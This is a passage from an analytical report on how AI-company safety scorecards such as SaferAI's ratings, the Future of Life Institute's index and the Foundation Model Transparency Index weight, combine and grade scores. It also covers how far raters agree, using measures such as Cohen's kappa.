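| Amazon | 11, 16, 23, 22 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 11 | No |
| Microsoft | 7, 13, 28, 24 | 18.0 | 15.7 | 7 | No |
| xAI | 22, 21, 5, 16 | 16.0 | 13.9 | 5 | No |
| NVIDIA | 14, 11, 14, 23 | 15.5 | 14.9 | 11 | No |

Anthropic has the highest arithmetic mean because of its high governance score. OpenAI's scores are more even, so it leads by seven points on lowest domain score and by less than one point on the geometric mean. OpenAI is also the only one of the twelve companies SaferAI rated that meets a minimum score of 25 in every domain.

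The combination rule also changes rankings further down the table. Amazon and Microsoft tie on the arithmetic mean, but Microsoft ranks lower under the other rules because it scored 7% for risk identification. xAI ranks eighth of the twelve companies on the arithmetic mean, just ahead of NVIDIA, but ties with Cohere for last on the minimum because its framework contains almost nothing on how it would reduce risks.

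A rater can allow partial compensation by using the power mean. With equal weights, it is *P* = ((*D*₁^*p* + … + *D*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*). Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls towards 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as *p* becomes a very large negative number, it approaches the minimum. Anthropic and OpenAI swap ranks at a *p* of about 0.4, and neither framework specifies whether *p* should be above or below that value.

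The height of a gate is equally open to choice. Any gate from 22 to 28 admits only OpenAI. Lowering it to 21 also admits Anthropic, and raising it to 29 admits no company. Gates and thresholds also decided the levels in the AgentStripes trial.

The result also depends on where in the scorecard the rater applies the rule. OpenAI scores 32% for risk identification as a whole but 0% for looking for unknown risks, one of the three groups of indicators in that domain. No company scores above 10% on that group, so a rule requiring at least 25% on every group would exclude every company. If the rater applied the geometric mean or the minimum to all 65 indicators, all twelve companies would score zero, because none of them promises not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

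### How firm OpenAI's lead is

OpenAI's lead on the geometric mean is fragile. SaferAI rounds its domain scores to whole numbers, so Anthropic could be ahead if the rounding favoured OpenAI and hurt Anthropic in all four domains, though that is unlikely. A more serious problem is that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives OpenAI 28% for risk analysis and evaluation in its main results but 25% in the detailed table in its appendix.

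| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI with 28% | OpenAI with 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 34.25 | 33.25 | 32.5 |
| Geometric mean | 32.4 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| Minimum | 21 | 28 | 25 |

With the lower figure, Anthropic leads on the geometric mean as well. The difference seems to come from one indicator, OpenAI's promise to halt development. The published weights give about 28% for the domain if the promise scores 50%, as in the main text, and about 24.9% if it scores 25%, the next step down on SaferAI's scale. At 24.9%, OpenAI would narrowly fail a gate of 25%, even though its rounded score would pass.

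OpenAI leads on the minimum score either way. At most, a careful reader could conclude that OpenAI's framework has fewer weak areas and that Anthropic's is better in its strongest areas.

### A different ranking from the weights alone

Changing the weights can reverse a ranking even if the rater keeps the arithmetic mean. Meta scores 23%, 27%, 20% and 15% in the four domains, and Google DeepMind scores 22%, 21%, 27% and 11%. With equal weights, Meta leads by 21.25 to 20.25. Suppose a rater thinks that reducing risks matters more than describing them, and counts risk treatment twice:

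- **Meta:** (23 + 27 + 2 × 20 + 15) / 5 = 21.0
- **Google DeepMind:** (22 + 21 + 2 × 27 + 11) / 5 = 21.6

Doubling the weight of risk treatment, which makes it 40% of the total, puts Google DeepMind in the lead. Any weight above about 34% would do the same if the other three domains shared the rest equally. In the current version of SaferAI's paper, Google DeepMind scores 12% for governance, which would raise its total to 21.8.

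The paper's inconsistent figures also affect this comparison. For risk analysis, the appendix gives Meta 30% and Google DeepMind 18%, while the main results give them 27% and 21%. With the appendix figures, Meta stays ahead after the doubling, by 21.6 to 21.2. A one-point lead either way is therefore too small to show that one company's framework is better.

### Weights that nobody chose

Some weights result from a scorecard's structure. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives each of its six domains a sixth of the overall score, but the domains contain different numbers of indicators.

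| Domain | Indicators | Average share of the overall score for each indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 4.2% |
| Existential safety | 4 | 4.2% |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | 4.2% |
| Risk assessment | 6 | 2.8% |
| Current harms | 9 | 1.9% |
| Information sharing | 10 | 1.7% |

Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. Together they account for 12.5% of the overall score on average, while tests for dangerous capabilities account for 2.8%. Few people would deliberately choose those proportions. Adding indicators to a domain also reduces the share of those already in it. When FLI added indicators on safety incidents and military use to the current harms domain, the average share of each of the other seven fell from 2.4% to 1.9%, although nobody had decided that privacy or watermarking was less important.

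These are only averages, since reviewers set their own weights within each domain. In its methodology, FLI acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose how to weight indicators and keeping grades consistent across panellists and domains. The table therefore shows what the structure implies when reviewers have no strong preferences, and the weights they actually used are unknown.

SaferAI does choose its weights, but it does so at several levels, and an indicator's share of the total comes from multiplying them. For example, justifying the exclusion of particular risks has half the weight of its group. The group has 40% of risk identification, which has 25% of the total:

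0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 5%

In SaferAI's ratings, explaining which risks a company left out has the largest share of any single indicator, tied with covering the known risks in the first place. The promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings is one level deeper and has a share of only 0.19%, about one twenty-seventh as much. All the indicators on containment measures, which protect a model from theft or escape, add up to 4.4%, and those on how secure a model must be at each level of danger add another 1.7%. A company could therefore gain almost as much by explaining which risks it left out as by meeting SaferAI's highest standard on every security indicator. Each weight may look sensible within its own group, but the shares that result from multiplying the weights are hard to defend.

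A domain also has more influence on a ranking if companies' scores in it vary widely. If every company had the same score in a domain, it would not affect the ranking, whatever its weight. In SaferAI's ratings, governance and risk analysis each have a weight of 25%, but governance scores range from 7% to 49% and risk analysis scores from 5% to 28%. Governance accounts for 40% of Anthropic's lead over Cohere, and risk analysis for 15%.

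### Testing the choice of weights

A composite indicator is a single figure that combines many measurements. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written jointly with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, deals with rankings of countries on subjects such as innovation. Raters of AI companies face the same problem of combining measurements. The handbook follows its step on weighting and aggregation with a separate step for testing the result, so a rater that publishes its weights still has to test the scores they produce.

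It covers several ways to choose weights, some of which would suit AI scorecards better than others:

- **Principal components analysis** derives weights from how the indicators vary together. With 65 indicators and only twelve companies, SaferAI has too little data for stable results. The method would also have no way to tell whether a practice prevents harm.
- **Budget allocation** asks experts to divide a fixed number of points among the indicators. FLI could do this with its existing panel, and readers would then see how much its reviewers disagree about priorities.
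- **The "benefit of the doubt" approach** gives each country, or here each company, the weights that show it in the best light. Without limits on the weights, Anthropic could put everything on governance and OpenAI everything on risk identification, and both would come first.

The OECD handbook covers additive, geometric and non-compensatory ways of combining scores. It uses an index of technological achievement to compare how the same countries rank under different methods and to examine what happens when two indicators are removed.

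The testing consists of an uncertainty analysis, which measures how much a result varies when the rater makes other reasonable choices, and a sensitivity analysis, which identifies the choices that cause the variation. A simple uncertainty analysis of SaferAI's ranking treats every division of the weight among the four domains as equally likely and calculates how often the top-ranked company stays first.

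| Comparison | Lead with equal weights | Share of weightings that keep the same leader |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic over G42 | 10 points | 100% |
| OpenAI over G42 | 9 points | 99% |
| Meta over Google DeepMind | 1 point | 70% |
| Anthropic over OpenAI | 1 point | 57% |

Anthropic beats G42 in every domain, so no weighting can reverse that result. It beats OpenAI under only 57% of weightings, or 65% with the appendix's lower figure for OpenAI. These shares include extreme weightings that no sensible rater would choose, such as 95% for a single domain, so they are a rough guide to how firm each result is.

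The result is close because Anthropic leads OpenAI by 14 points in governance and 3 in risk treatment but trails by 6 in risk identification and 7 in risk analysis. Doubling the weight of either risk identification or risk analysis would put OpenAI first. The choice between the two companies therefore depends mostly on how much a reader values Anthropic's written commitments on oversight, reporting and audits.

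Neither SaferAI's paper nor FLI's methodology describes testing how different weights would change the results. SaferAI discusses how subjective its indicator scores are and had other researchers review them, but that addresses errors in the scores, not the choice of weights. Outsiders can run the test themselves because SaferAI publishes its scores and weights. With FLI's index, they can vary the weights of the six domains but can't test the reviewers' priorities within each domain, because individual grades are confidential. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.88 to 0.87 in that index, and doubling the weight of governance, where Z.ai got an F and Alibaba Cloud a D−, would almost certainly reverse their order.

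### When an average is the right rule

A sensitivity test can show that the combination rule matters, but the rater still has to choose a rule and should base it on how the practices reduce risk.

An average suits practices that reduce separate risks, as long as the weights reflect the size of each risk.

If the practices protect against the same risk, an average can be too high or too low. Suppose two companies each have two safeguards against one kind of attack, and each figure is the chance that one safeguard works, independently of the other.

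| | Company E: 90% and 10% | Company F: 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of stopping the attack if both safeguards must work | 9% | 25% |
| Chance of stopping the attack if either is enough | 91% | 75% |

If both safeguards must work, company F is safer, and the geometric mean ranks the companies correctly because it depends on the product of the two figures. If either safeguard is enough, company E is safer, and its one excellent safeguard deserves even more credit than an average gives it. The same reasoning can guide the choice of rule for a scorecard, although SaferAI's figures don't belong in this table because scorecard percentages are not probabilities.

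SaferAI's first three domains look more like steps that must all work. A company has to notice a risk, decide how much of it to accept and then reduce it to that level. Even excellent safeguards do little about a risk that nobody looked for. This favours the geometric mean for those domains, although a safeguard designed for one risk sometimes happens to reduce another.

### Whether strong governance can offset weak security

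Governance is harder to classify because it affects safety through the other domains. A company with clear responsibilities, independent auditors and staff who can safely report problems is more likely to discover that its security is poor and fix it. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets a board committee review management's decisions and the full board reverse them. If its models are not yet very dangerous, a company with weak security and strong governance may be in a better position than one with average scores for both, because it has time to improve, which is a good argument for letting strong scores partly offset weak ones.

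Good governance can't make up for weak security once a model is dangerous enough to be worth stealing, because a committee can't recover stolen model weights. From then on, good governance matters only if it has already led to good security, which the security score should show.

SaferAI's weights let a company offset missing containment measures with points from elsewhere, to a degree that most readers wouldn't expect and few would consider fair. Anthropic scores 40% for containment measures. If it deleted all of them from its framework, its total would fall by 40 × 4.4%, or about 1.75 points, to 32.5%. That would put it in second place, still eight points ahead of G42. It could then recover the loss without restoring any containment measures. A management risk committee as well described as G42's would add about 1.4 points, and a central risk team like NVIDIA's would add about 0.4.

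### Whether one gap should decide a company's tier

The case for letting a single gap determine the overall rating is strongest when attackers are looking for gaps. An attacker who wants a dangerous model can try to steal it or get past the safeguards on the public service. The attacker will choose the easier route, so the company's protection is about as good as its weaker defence. Averaging the two defences overstates that protection unless they are equally strong.

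A rule based on a company's lowest score may reflect the rater's standard more than the company's conduct. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, even a company that did everything the industry has so far put in writing would score only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, so it would fail a required minimum of 40% in every domain. FLI's index has a similar problem because existential safety is the lowest grade for each of the top four companies. Using the lowest grade as the overall result would turn Anthropic's C+ into a D+ and make the other five domains irrelevant to its result.

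Mistakes by raters are also more damaging when every requirement is a gate. Suppose a company really does meet every requirement, and a rater recognises this correctly 95% of the time for each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that the company passes is 0.95^*k* for *k* requirements:

- **4 requirements:** 81%
- **18 requirements**, the number of key process areas in the CMM: 40%
- **65 requirements**, the number of SaferAI's indicators: 4%

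Many of the same errors would cancel out in an average. A rater who wants gates should therefore use only a few and reserve them for practices that the value of the others depends on.

Security against theft is the obvious candidate for a minimum score. If SaferAI kept its average but required at least 20% for containment measures, Meta would fail with 10%, despite ranking fourth overall. xAI, Naver and Magic would fail by similar or larger margins, and Cohere would fail by one point. Google DeepMind, whose overall score is close to Meta's, would pass with 25%. The minimum would separate the two companies for a clear reason, because Meta's framework includes very little about how the company would keep a dangerous model from being stolen.

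## What each format hides

Every label leaves out part of what the rater found. If SaferAI required at least 20% for containment measures and published only "pass" or "fail", readers would not learn that Cohere had missed by one point and Meta by ten. Letter grades, percentages and maturity tiers leave out different information, and a rater can restore most of it by publishing a little more beside the label.

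### Letters and grade boundaries

A letter covers a range of scores, so a reader can't tell whether a company is near the top or the bottom. This matters most when comparing a company's grades over time. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the Winter 2025 edition of its index in December 2025 and the next edition, Summer 2026, in July 2026. The last column below shows the grade each company would have got in July if FLI had rounded scores to the nearest letter.

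| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score | 2026 grade if rounded to the nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67, C+ | 2.66, C+ | −0.01 | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.31, C+ | 2.28, C | −0.03 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08, C | 2.01, C | −0.07 | C |
| Meta | 1.10, D | 1.32, D+ | +0.22 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12, D | 0.88, D− | −0.24 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98, D− | 0.87, D− | −0.11 | D |
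| xAI | 1.17, D | 0.65, F | −0.52 | D− |
| DeepSeek | 1.02, D | 0.47, F | −0.55 | D− |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33, F | | F |

OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 and its grade dropped from a C+ to a C. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as far and Alibaba Cloud's almost four times as far, but both kept their grades. The arrows in the July scorecard mark changes in grade since the previous edition, so OpenAI has a down arrow while Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud have none.

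A couple of small decisions by reviewers could have caused OpenAI's drop. FLI doesn't publish how many people grade each domain. If four people do, one reviewer lowering one grade by a single step (0.3 points) would lower the overall score by 0.3 / (4 × 6), or about 0.013. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, so it would have kept that grade if two reviewers had each raised one grade by a step. Two of the eight reviewers on the December panel had also left by July and a new one had joined, which alone could easily change the score by 0.03.

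The boundaries assume that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) rounds every score down to the letter below. The December edition supports this, since all 48 of its domain grades fit the scores printed beside them. Google DeepMind's 2.68 for risk assessment, for example, is a C+, although a B− starts at 2.7. Rounding to the nearest letter would have raised six of the nine overall grades in July. Anthropic would have received a B−, OpenAI would have kept its C+, and only Mistral would have failed. Rounding down makes sense if a letter means that a company has reached a certain standard. But two of FLI's main results, that no company scored above a C+ and that three failed, depend on this rule, which readers have to work out for themselves.

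An unchanged overall grade can also hide changes in the domain grades. Anthropic's overall score barely moved between the two editions, but all six of its domain grades changed. Risk assessment fell from a B to a C+ and information sharing from an A− to a B+, while the other four each rose by one step. FLI addresses this by publishing the domain grades beside the overall one.

FLI prints the overall score beside the overall letter, so readers can see how narrowly OpenAI missed a C+. In July, however, it stopped printing domain scores. From Anthropic's six domain letters alone, a reader can work out only that the company's overall score lies between 2.55 and 2.90, a range that includes both C+ and B−.

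The missing domain scores matter most for an F, which covers scores from 0 up to 0.7, a range about twice as wide as that of most other grades. In December, five companies got an F for existential safety. xAI scored 0.40, Z.ai and Meta scored 0.33, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud scored 0. A zero means that every reviewer gave an F, while each of the other three companies got a better grade from at least one reviewer. In July, six companies got an F in this domain, and without the scores readers can't tell which of them got an F from every reviewer.

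An F can mean that a company has a bad safety framework or that it has none. On the grading scale in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 AI Safety Index, a company got an F for safety frameworks if reviewers had very little confidence that its framework would prevent catastrophe, or if it had no framework.

### One-point gaps in percentages

Percentages don't jump at a boundary, but they make small differences look meaningful. SaferAI gives Anthropic 34% and OpenAI 33%, although its raters score each indicator in steps of 10, 15 or 25 points. The indicator for explaining which risks a company left out is worth 5% of the total, so raising it from 25% to 50% adds 1.25 points. A single borderline decision could therefore reverse the order of the top two companies. Stelling and colleagues accept that the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is not always sharp and that reasonable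 evaluators might disagree.

Averaging cancels out many such errors, so the total is more precise than the individual scores. Suppose the 65 indicators had equal weights and the error in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points, independent of the others. The standard deviation of the error would then be 10/√65, or about 1.2 points, for one company's total and about 1.8 points for the gap between two companies. Random error could easily produce a one-point gap, but it would be very unlikely to produce Anthropic's ten-point lead over G42. SaferAI's unequal weights make the error larger than this. A rater who read one company's whole framework generously would also make it larger, because those errors would all raise the company's total instead of canceling out.

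SaferAI has scored the same document twice and published different totals. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy got 36% in June 2025, according to figures the Future of Life Institute reproduced for its reviewers, and 34% in SaferAI's later paper. That two-point drop is twice Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. The score for risk analysis and evaluation fell from 26% to 21%. SaferAI used 66 indicators in June and 65 in the paper, and it may have revised some definitions, so the difference doesn't measure rating error. But anyone who saw only the two totals would think that Anthropic had weakened its commitments.

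A rater can show this uncertainty by publishing a range. SaferAI's raters could mark the indicators they found hard to score, move each one step up and one step down, and publish the highest and lowest totals. Neither SaferAI nor FLI publishes ranges. AgentStripes publishes a range for an AI agent when its level can't be determined.

SaferAI could also publish groups instead of exact ranks. Its totals fall into three groups: Anthropic and OpenAI at 33% to 34%, seven companies at 16% to 24%, and three at 8% to 11%. Grouping would stop readers from treating a one-point lead as meaningful, but it would bring back the problem of boundaries. NVIDIA, at 16%, would be grouped with G42, at 24%, but not with Magic, which is closer to it at 11%.

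### What 34% is a percentage of

Anthropic's 34% is a share of an aspirational checklist, and SaferAI doesn't specify what total would be good enough. Readers are likely to assume a pass mark like those used in school, perhaps 50% or 60%, but nothing in the method supports that. A company might need close to 100% on security but be able to skip several other items without much danger.

SaferAI's labels for its scale don't help readers interpret a total either. On a single indicator, 25% means "partially addressed" and 50% "moderately addressed", so a total of 36% suggests a modest effort on everything. A uniformly mediocre framework could have got the same total as Anthropic's, which in June 2025 scored 0% on 14 of the 66 indicators and 75% or more on another 16. Anthropic's framework was very specific about how often the company would test its models but had nothing on looking for unknown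 risks.

The best remedy for this is to publish the parts, as SaferAI already does. Its paper gives a score, quotations and reasons for all 780 combinations of company and indicator. It also gives two reference points for the total, the median of 18% and the peer ceiling of 51%. Anthropic's 34% is nearly twice the median and two-thirds of the ceiling. Both reference points are based on what other companies have written, so they don't show what score a company ought to reach.

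### Companies that share a tier

A tier shows more clearly than a percentage what a company definitely has. A company at level 3 meets every requirement up to that level, while a company with 60% could be missing almost anything. But a tier shows very little about companies that fall short of it.

A reader can infer little from a level 1 rating under the Capability Maturity Model. The model has 18 key process areas. If an assessor marks each one as achieved or not achieved, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible results. An organisation stays at level 1 if it misses any of the six areas at level 2, which is true of 63 out of every 64 possible results. The share of real organisations rated level 1 would be different, because they aren't spread evenly across these results.

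FLI's grades show what a tier would hide about AI companies. If a tier required at least a C in every domain, all nine companies would have missed it in July. Anthropic and OpenAI would have failed only on existential safety, Google DeepMind on existential safety and governance, and Mistral on all six domains. Meta's improvement since December and DeepSeek's steep decline would not have shown. No company would have reached this tier in any of FLI's four editions, because none has scored above a D+ for existential safety.

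The easiest remedy is to name the requirement that a company missed. Anthropic's customers and managers would learn far more from "below tier 1: existential safety" than from "below tier 1". A rater could also add a count, such as five of six requirements met for Anthropic and none for Mistral. A fuller remedy is to give each process its own level, as the continuous form of CMMI does and as Homewood and colleagues propose for safety commitments.

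A rater could also add a lower tier, in the range where the companies score. A tier requiring at least a D in every domain would have separated Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from the other six in July. But a rater who chooses that threshold because it separates the companies is basing it on how they compare with each other instead of what they ought to do.

### Absolute and relative standards

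FLI and SaferAI both score companies against absolute standards, which are fixed descriptions of good practice. Their readers also see a ranking, which is relative because it compares companies with each other.

A company can rise in a ranking while its score falls. Alibaba Cloud went from last of eight companies in December to sixth of nine in July, although its score fell from 0.98 to 0.87. Meta climbed from sixth to fourth. Its score improved, but it would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai, the two companies directly above it in December, had both fallen below that.

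Rankings also don't show a decline that every company shares. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally. If they had all lost the same number of points for this, their order would not have changed. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' own safety frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry.

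Absolute standards can also mislead, because their wording can change while the letters stay the same. In FLI's 2024 edition, a C for risk assessment meant a serious effort with notable limitations. By Summer 2025 it meant "moderate confidence with concerning gaps" in detecting dangerous capabilities. The basis for the grade changed from effort to results, so a C in one edition is not equivalent to a C in the other.

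Reviewers can also end up grading companies against each other instead of against the scale. In the Summer 2025 edition, the reviewer who gave Anthropic the highest score of any company for risk assessment wrote that she had "very low confidence that dangerous capabilities are being detected in time". Low confidence was a D on that edition's scale, but Anthropic's published grade for the domain was a C+. Her grade is confidential, so she may have given a D that other reviewers' higher grades outweighed, or she may have graded Anthropic generously because its rivals were worse. Either way, readers couldn't tell from the C+ that she had so little confidence.

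Printing each grade's definition on the scorecard would help reviewers and readers remember the standard. FLI included its definitions in the appendix of the Summer 2025 edition, but the results table shows only how letters convert to numbers.

### Whether the best practice would be enough

None of the three formats shows whether a company with the highest possible marks would be safe. The answer also changes as models improve, because a safeguard that is adequate for one model may be too weak for the next.

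A rater who checks only whether a company tests its models could keep giving it the same mark even as the tests become less informative. Companies often measure a model's hacking skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which it has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system. According to the evidence that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of one set of 35 challenges on a single attempt. Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had reached the top of nearly all such tests, and it added harder ones, including attacks on the Firefox browser. A company that kept running only the old tests would learn less from each new model.

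A steady score is hard to interpret. Anthropic's overall scores in the last three editions of FLI's index were 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66, while the model under review changed from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.7. The Summer 2025 scale defines a C for safety frameworks as moderate confidence that the framework prevents catastrophic risks. If reviewers apply that literally, a more dangerous model needs a better framework to earn the same letter, and a steady grade means the company has kept up. A steady percentage on SaferAI's fixed checklist means only that the commitments are about as complete as before, even if the models now need much stronger commitments. FLI's panel concluded in 2026 that companies had not kept pace with their models' capabilities, but few readers would guess that from Anthropic's scores.

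A rater could deal with this by stating which models a rating covers and what would make it expire. A tier could require stronger safeguards from companies whose models can help someone make a biological weapon, much as the companies' own safety levels do. FLI comes closest to judging whether practices would be enough, because its existential safety grades concern systems more capable than today's, but those grades rest on reviewers' forecasts. A firmer judgement would need evidence that a given safeguard keeps a given risk below a stated limit, and companies have so far given raters very little of it.

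## How far raters and scorecards agree

Companies give raters little firm evidence, so raters have to interpret what the companies write, and two raters might interpret it differently. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI means little if another team applying SaferAI's checklist to the same documents would have put OpenAI ahead. The usual test of agreement is to have two people score the same material independently and measure how often their scores match. Of the main scorecards, only Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index publishes the result of such a test.

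### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that two raters score identically. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 practices using the ISO standard's four ratings. Rows show the first rater's ratings and columns show the second's.

| | Not achieved | Partially | Largely | Fully | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not achieved** | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
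| **Partially** | 2 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 30 |
| **Largely** | 0 | 14 | 14 | 2 | 30 |
| **Fully** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| **Total** | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on the 64 practices along the diagonal, so percentage agreement is 64%. Luck accounts for some of this. If both raters handed out the same proportions of each rating at random, they would still match on 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 26% of practices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then:

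κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here κ = (0.64 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) = 0.51, so the raters achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

If "largely" and "fully" are merged into a pass and the other two ratings into a fail, eight of the disagreements disappear, because both raters were on the same side of the line. Percentage agreement rises to 72%, though the raters are no more careful than before. Chance agreement also rises, to 50%, so kappa falls to 0.44. The raters still disagree between "partially" and "largely" on 28 practices, and those disagreements now determine whether a practice passes.

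Two people scoring at random would agree on one item in seven (14%) on a seven-level scale like SaferAI's and on half the items on a yes-or-no scale. A scheme with three tiers therefore tends to show higher percentage agreement than one with seven levels, even if its raters are no better. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it would be zero for random scorers on either scale. Merging levels can also raise kappa if raters mostly disagreed between the levels that were merged, but the rating then contains less information.

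Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, if most items get the same rating. Suppose two raters each give "no" to 90 items out of 100 and agree on 90 of the 100. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9² + 0.1²), so kappa is only 0.44. This prevalence effect would matter for SaferAI, because almost every company scores zero on some of its indicators. A rating organization should publish both percentage agreement and kappa, and preferably the full table comparing the two raters' ratings.

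### What the main scorecards publish

For the first Transparency Index, in 2023, two researchers independently answered yes or no for each of 100 indicators at ten companies. Stanford CRFM reports a kappa of 0.67 for that edition and calls this "substantial" agreement, following a common set of labels for kappa values. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) describes the same procedure for 14 companies. The later editions give only percentage agreement, but their average scores allow a rough estimate of kappa.

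| Edition | Answers scored | Disagreements | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 0.67 |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | About 0.70 (estimate) |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | About 0.78 (estimate) |

The estimates assume that each researcher answered yes as often as the final average score implies (58% of the time in 2024 and 41% in 2025). The same assumption gives 0.68 for 2023, close to the published value. The improvement in 2025 could come from clearer indicators, since Wan and colleagues rewrote many of them, or from a different set of companies.

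An agreement rate of 89.4% means that the two researchers disagreed on about 11 indicators per company. If each were equally likely to be the one who awarded the disputed point, their totals for the same company would typically differ by about three points. That difference is very small compared with the gap between IBM's 95 and xAI's 14, but it could change the order of companies with similar scores. The published scores should be more reliable than either researcher's first attempt, because the two discussed every disagreement and settled on an answer.

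The figures don't cover later changes to a score. In 2023 companies had two weeks to object to their scores. In 2024 the team exchanged emails and held video meetings with companies over several weeks, and companies disclosed new information during that process. Wan and colleagues found that in 2025 the companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher. Two researchers with the same limited information about an unresponsive company may agree on every indicator, yet both would give it more points if it answered their questions.

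SaferAI does not publish an agreement figure. Stelling and colleagues explain that one researcher gave the initial scores for risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and another gave those for governance. Two more researchers then reviewed all the scores for consistency and sound reasoning, and the team revised them "until disagreements were minimal". This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it can't show how reliable the method is, because the process is designed to end in near-complete agreement. A reviewer who sees a score and the argument for it may also accept the score without having reached it independently.

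The division of scoring among researchers also matters for the ranking. Scores vary most in governance, the domain that gives Anthropic its lead over OpenAI. Readers can't tell from the published scores whether companies differ most in governance or the researcher who scored it was more willing to use the top of the scale.

It would take SaferAI fairly little work to measure how often another rater agrees with its scores. Someone outside the team could redo a random 200 of its 780 scores, using only the frameworks and the checklist. If the true agreement rate were about 80%, this sample would estimate it to within about six percentage points. Another organisation could do this without asking permission, since SaferAI publishes its checklists and scores.

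The Future of Life Institute could calculate how far its reviewers agree, because several of them grade each domain, but it keeps the individual grades confidential and publishes no measure of how far they differ. Disagreement could have a large effect on the scores. If four reviewers' grades for one company in one domain had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, or about two letter steps, their average would have a standard error of 0.3, or one full step. Over six domains, the standard error would shrink to about 0.12 if the errors were independent, but it would be larger if the same reviewers were generous to a company in every domain. Errors of this size could easily reverse Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud, but not Anthropic's lead of 1.34 over Meta.

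Low agreement on FLI's panel would also be hard to interpret. FLI lets each reviewer decide which indicators matter most, so two reviewers can read the evidence the same way and still give different letter grades. An agreement figure for whole domains would combine this difference in priorities with ordinary mistakes, but grades for each indicator would separate the two.

AI Lab Watch has no agreement figure to publish, since Stein-Perlman produces it alone.

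### What trained assessors achieved in software

In the 1990s, the SPICE (Software Process Improvement and Capability Determination) trials tested drafts of ISO/IEC 15504, the predecessor of the current ISO standard for rating processes. Khaled El Emam, a software engineering researcher, and several colleagues used the trials to measure how well assessors agreed when rating software processes.

*Benchmarking Kappa* (El Emam, 1999) analysed ratings of 70 software processes from 19 projects in seven European organisations. Each assessment team split into two groups, which attended the same interviews and inspected the same documents but rated the processes separately before meeting to settle on a final rating. El Emam used the results to set benchmarks for kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, in software process assessment. He concluded that values below 0.45 were poor and that assessors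 should aim for at least 0.62.

These assessors had training, a four-point scale, internal records and staff to question. Raters of AI companies mostly lack access to internal records and staff, so they have little reason to assume that they would agree closely. Agreement on the Transparency Index is above 0.62, but its raters have an easier task, because whether a company has disclosed the size of its training data is closer to a matter of fact than whether it manages its testing process well.

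The trials also overstate how closely two ratings of a company would agree in practice, because both groups heard the same answers from the same people. A second team hired a month later would probably hold different interviews and review different sample projects and documents. The trials did not measure how much that would change the rating.

### A tiered scheme tested with different evidence

*AgentStripes*, the scheme that awards AI agents up to seven stripes, includes a test of both kinds of variation.

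Three language models rate each capability, and the median is the final rating. The models see only a dossier of up to 90,000 characters of the release's code and documentation, which a program selects by a fixed order of priority. If a capability might depend on a file outside the dossier, the models are supposed to abstain.

Naik and colleagues compared panels in two ways:

| | Same dossier, new panel | New panel, and usually a different dossier |
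|---|---|---|
| Agents compared | 30 | 22 |
| Levels that matched | 27 | 11 |
| Matches expected by chance | About 16 | About 10 |
| Kappa for levels | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Alpha for the underlying ratings | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The last row uses Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle several raters and missing ratings, and treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones. The levels were about as repeatable as a good human assessment when the evidence was the same, but matched barely more often than chance when it was different. The panels changed in both comparisons, so the dossier is the more likely cause of the lower agreement. In a further check, new panels rated eight agents on an unchanged dossier, and all eight levels stayed the same.

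The ratings of individual capabilities agreed well even when the levels did not. Alpha, which measures this agreement, counts only the capabilities that both panels rated. More than half of the changes between dossiers (116 of 219) were capabilities that one panel rated and the other left blank. If a gate is left blank, it is unclear whether the agent passes, and the scheme reports the lower of the possible levels. One missing file can therefore lower an agent's level even though nobody has found a fault.

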